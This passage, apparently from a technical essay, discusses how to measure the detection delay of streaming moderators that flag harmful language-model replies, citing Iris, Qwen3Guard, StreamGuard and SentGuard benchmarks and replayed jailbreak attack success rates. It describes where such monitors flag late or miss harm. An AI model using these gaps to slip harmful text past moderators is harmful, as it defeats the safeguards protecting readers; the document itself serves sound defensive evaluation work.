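Misses need a separate count, because a moderator that misses more replies can have a lower mean delay over the ones it catches. If X also missed reply 4, its mean delay would fall from 6.3 tokens to 4.3. One solution is to take the median over all harmful replies, treating a miss as longer than any delay. The median is then 6 tokens for X, whether or not it catches reply 4, and 25 for Y. Another solution is to measure the share of all harmful replies flagged within a chosen number of tokens. Within ten tokens of onset, X flags 60% and Y flags none.

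Flags that come before the onset also need their own category. Such a flag may be a false alarm that happened to fall in a harmful reply, or a justified reaction to a suspicious prompt. If the evaluator recorded it as a delay of −30 tokens, it would offset a late flag elsewhere in the average delay.

The number of harmful tokens released before the flag is the measure closest to what the reader experiences. With a six-token buffer and no other delays, X releases six harmful tokens in reply 4 and none in the first three replies. Y releases 14, 19, 9 and 74 in the same four replies. If reply 5 contains 120 harmful tokens, both settings release all of them, and over the five replies X releases an average of 25 per reply and Y an average of 47. This measure puts delays and misses on one scale, but it treats every token after onset as equally harmful, and one long missed reply can outweigh many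 short delays.

### When a flag at any point counts

When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on recorded attacks, they graded the harmfulness of each complete reply, but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point. A flag on the last token of weapon-making instructions therefore counted as much as a flag on the first. They note in a footnote that this method may underestimate the attack success rate.

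The rule also favours heavy smoothing, because a longer average improves the score by removing false alarms, while its delay lowers the score only if the reply ends before the flag. A window length chosen this way may be too long for a service that shows text immediately.

A stricter test grades only the text that the reader would have received before the flag, as Anthropic did for its January 2025 classifier.

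If a full regrading is too expensive, an evaluator can count the flags in two ways and compare the results. Alfano and colleagues did this when they replayed recorded attacks with Iris. An automated attacker had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, a rate of 8.27%. Counting flags raised at any time up to the end of the reply lowers this rate to 0.56%, and counting only those raised before the answer began lowers it to 0.72%.

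For these attacks, the counting rule makes little difference, because nearly all the flags came before the answer. The rate for text that reached a reader should lie between the two figures, since some of the 24 flags raised during an answer may have come before anything harmful.

Averages over attempts can also hide how many harmful goals an attacker still achieves. The attacks pursued 88 such goals. Without Iris, the attacker succeeded at least once on 77 of them, and 16 still had at least one unflagged success with it. The attacker received no feedback from Iris, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone who adapted to it.

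### First flags in long sessions

The counting rule matters much more in long agent sessions, where harmful and harmless passages alternate. Alfano and colleagues compared the position of the first flag with that of the first passage labelled harmful in 2,828 harmful test sessions. They had set the thresholds to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions.

| First flag | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
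| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 9.9% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56.1% |
| After it | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

Iris caught 94% of these sessions under the any-point rule, but it had raised a flag by the end of the first harmful passage in only 66%.

Iris's 93.1% recall for harmful passages doesn't reveal this gap either, although the probe missed the first one in about a third of harmful sessions. The sessions contain roughly nine harmful passages each, and the later ones may be easier to recognise because the user's aim has become obvious. A late first flag isn't always a failure, though. If the first harmful passage is the user's request, a flag on the model's next step could still come before the model gives any real help.

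Some of the early flags may be correct. In harmful sessions, Iris flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% of passages in wholly harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged passages from harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

These timing figures provide almost no evidence about smoothing. Iris doesn't smooth its logits, so averaging them did not cause the 795 late flags. The test sessions also have about 2,000 tokens per labelled passage. A smoothing delay of 12 tokens would rarely move a flag from one passage to the next, so a comparison at this scale would not show it.

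### Benchmarks that mark where harm begins

Measuring a delay of a few tokens requires replies with a marked onset. Three datasets provide some form of onset label, and their developers report timing in different ways:

| Test data | What the label marks | Published timing result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 813 answers | First unsafe sentence | 86.0% of first flags fall in that sentence |
| Qwen3Guard, 569 answers with reasoning | First unsafe sentence | 66.8% flagged within 128 tokens |
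| StreamSafe, 517 unsafe or uncertain replies | First sentence with evidence of harm | SentGuard flags 89.8% by the second sentence |
| FineHarm, about 12,800 harmful replies before splitting | Content words in harmful sentences | Flag after 18% of the reply on average |

One example in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is a four-sentence answer to a question about carbon monoxide poisoning. The first sentence describes where the gas comes from. The annotators marked the second, which lists ways to poison oneself.

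The 86.0% figure is encouraging, but a sentence is a coarse unit for comparing averages. If one setting flags a 20-token unsafe sentence at the fourth token and another flags it at the sixteenth, both score a hit. The result for reasoning text is coarser still, because 128 tokens is more than ten times the 12-token smoothing delay in the earlier example.

Kavumba and colleagues used the 813 answers to test StreamGuard, which predicts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence and late if it came afterwards. They chose this cutoff because an unsafe sentence often begins with neutral words, so its first token is a poor estimate of the onset.

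| Model | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard leads because it misses fewer replies, not because it flags the same replies sooner. Of the replies each model caught, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 97.6% on time. Without the separate column for misses, StreamGuard's lead would look like faster detection.

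An evaluation of timeliness also needs a false positive rate, because a moderator that flagged every reply at its first token would be on time in 100% of cases. On a separate set of harmless replies that share many words with unsafe requests, the two models flagged 4.5% and 4.6%, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Kavumba and colleagues' variations of StreamGuard show how on-time flags and false flags rise and fall together. They produced each training target by generating 16 continuations of a partial reply and having a guard model score them. Using the mean of the 16 scores gave the results in the table. Using the highest score raised on-time flags to 95.1%, but also raised false flags from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced on-time flags to 82.5% and false flags to 4.1%. Without recalibrated thresholds, it isn't clear whether any variant detects harm sooner or is just more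 or less sensitive.

The 813 answers are also limited as a test of smoothing because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. As explained earlier, replies that are harmful from the start understate the delay of long windows. A window that continues from the prompt doesn't solve this, because the request was probably harmful too.

Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe to train and test SentGuard. Its "sentences" are short, because the program that splits the text also breaks it at commas. They report the share of harmful replies flagged by the first, second, fourth and sixth sentence:

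| Model on StreamSafe | By sentence 1 | By sentence 2 | By sentence 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 25.7% | 36.9% | 90.9% |
| LlamaGuard3, 8B | 41.9% | 74.8% | 87.7% |

These counts begin at the start of the reply rather than where the harm begins, so a flag at the second sentence could be late, if the first was harmful, or premature, if the harm begins in the fifth. LlamaGuard3's 74.8% is much higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's 36.9%, but LlamaGuard3 also flagged 59.4% of the safe replies at some point, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard also has an advantage because it was trained on other examples from the same dataset.

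Yu and colleagues also report the mean position of the first flag, but leave missed replies out of the mean. A better measure would be the number of sentences between the onset of harm and the flag. They could calculate this from the onset labels in their dataset, which they already used to choose training examples just before and after the harm begins.

*From Judgment to Interference* reports the stopping point of a classifier trained on FineHarm as a share of the reply's length. About half of the harmful replies triggered a stop within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% did so within the first 30%. These figures show how much of the reply the moderator cut off, but not how long it took to stop after the harm began. If a moderator stops a 1,000-token reply at token 180, the delay is 171 tokens if the harm began at token 10 and 6 tokens if it began at token 175.

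### Which token is the onset?

The datasets also define the onset differently. FineHarm has the finest labels, but they were produced by a rule. A language model labeled whole sentences, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence was then marked as harmful. Under this rule, "kitchen" is a harmful word if it appears in a sentence about making poison. FineHarm's developers chose the rule after two other methods failed to give reasonable labels. They had first compared how likely each word was under an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, then asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

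Papers could report different detection delays for equally fast moderators if they measure from different points. Suppose an unsafe sentence runs from token 41 to token 60, its first content word is token 43, and the moderator raises a flag at token 52. Counting token 52, the delay is 12 tokens from the start of the sentence and 10 from the first content word. Relative to the end of the sentence, the flag is 8 tokens early.

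An evaluator can reliably compare the delays of two smoothing settings even with imprecise onset labels, as long as both settings run on the same replies and catch them. If one setting flags a reply at token 52 and another at token 64, the second is 12 tokens slower wherever the onset is. Label errors can matter more for measures with a cutoff. For example, the share of replies flagged within ten tokens of onset could change a great deal if every label moved by five tokens.

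The Qwen3Guard developers removed replies on which their annotators disagreed, so harm probably begins more clearly in the remaining replies than in ordinary traffic. The removed replies may include many in which harm builds up gradually. In the earlier calculation, the 16-token window was the fastest for a gradual rise, while a sudden onset favoured the four-token window. A test set without gradual cases could therefore make short windows look better than they are.

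A team could keep such replies and report the delay from both the earliest and the latest annotated onset. It could also join a harmless opening to harmful text at a known token, which gives an exact onset and lets the team vary the opening's length. However, the join may be easier to detect than a natural shift to harmful text.

### A fair sweep

No published study of streaming moderation appears to plot detection delay against recall for a range of window lengths or smoothing factors, with each setting recalibrated to the same false positive rate. Anthropic varied the training window, and He and colleagues varied α, but both reported detection results and not delay. Alfano and colleagues tried only windows of one and four tokens. *Run One, Get Two* measured delays at two false-alarm budgets but didn't vary the smoothing.

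The closest published experiment is in *From Judgment to Interference*, which stops a reply once the classifier has marked k tokens as harmful. The count never falls, so the tokens needn't be consecutive. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%.

The experiment kept the threshold for marking a token fixed as k increased, so the loss of recall may not come from waiting for more evidence alone. Given the dataset's mix of harmful and harmless replies, the precision figures imply false flags on about 15% of harmless replies at k = 1 and 1.5% at k = 10. A lower token threshold at k = 10 might have recovered much of the lost recall. The results also don't include how many tokens of delay each increase in k added.

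A team with its own classifier can run a better test as follows:

1. Collect harmless exchanges for calibration, harmful exchanges with onset labels, and harmless exchanges from sources that the calibration set doesn't cover.
2. Run the classifier once on all of them and save the raw logit of every token.
3. Apply each smoothing setting to the saved logits. Reasonable choices are windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and the matching values of α.
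4. Calibrate a separate threshold for each setting on the highest average in every calibration exchange.
5. Apply the thresholds to the harmful exchanges and record recall, delays, misses and flags before the onset.
6. Plot each setting as a point, with the median delay on one axis and recall on the other.

The sweep needs little computation because it reuses saved logits and doesn't run the language model again. Ten million logits, enough for 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens, take up 40 megabytes. But the sweep tests only the smoothing applied in use. To find the best window for training, the team has to train a new probe for each window length and repeat the sweep for each probe.

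On the plot, one setting is clearly better than another if it has higher recall and a shorter delay. Otherwise the choice depends on how much harm a few extra tokens can do. Separate plots for blatant and subtle harm, and for short and long harmful passages, would show whether one setting works acceptably for all of them. With a single average, a window that catches long instructions quickly could score well even if it misses every one-sentence threat.

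### Matching lengths and allowing for chance

The harmless and harmful exchanges should have similar lengths, because every extra token is another chance for a flag. In FineHarm, harmful replies average about 416 words and harmless ones about 216. A moderator that flagged one word in a thousand at random would appear to detect harm, because it would flag 34% of replies with the harmful average length and 19% of those with the harmless average. The calibration set should also match the lengths in real traffic, or the threshold will produce too many or too few false flags.

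Thresholds set for a low false-flag rate are uncertain too. If a threshold flags ten of 10,000 calibration exchanges, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Since each setting has its own threshold, part of the difference between two settings may come from a handful of unusual exchanges.

Resampling can estimate this uncertainty. Alfano and colleagues drew 2,000 random resamples of their test sessions, kept related sessions together, and used the same resamples for every classifier. They held the thresholds fixed, so their error ranges exclude calibration uncertainty. A smoothing sweep should also resample the calibration set and recompute every threshold. If one setting is faster than another in some resamples and slower in others, the data don't establish which is faster.

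### Testing on unseen traffic

The chosen setting then needs to be tested on traffic not used for calibration. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless sessions, Iris flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in its main test set. The rate was 2.5% for synthetic sessions and 6.9% for sessions from real use. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside collection, it was 0.56%.

Heavy smoothing may make such shifts more serious. Suppose users bring a new harmless topic like the earlier virology lecture, with an average logit of −1 instead of −4. The calibrated thresholds from the example with independent noise then give very different results:

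| Setting | Calibrated threshold | Tokens at or above the threshold on the new topic |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 6.66 | 0.1% |
| Window, M = 4 | 1.33 | 3% |
| Window, M = 16 | −1.33 | 70% |

All three settings would cause too many false flags in long replies, but the 16-token window would flag nearly every reply on the topic, even short ones. Averaging let calibration move the threshold close to the ordinary harmless score, which shortened the delay but left little room for a topic that scores higher. A sweep on familiar traffic alone would show the shorter delay but not this risk.

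Before letting a new setting stop replies, a team can run it in the background on live traffic and record what it would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with their production system. Such a trial measures the flag rate, but it can't measure recall unless someone finds and labels the harmful exchanges.
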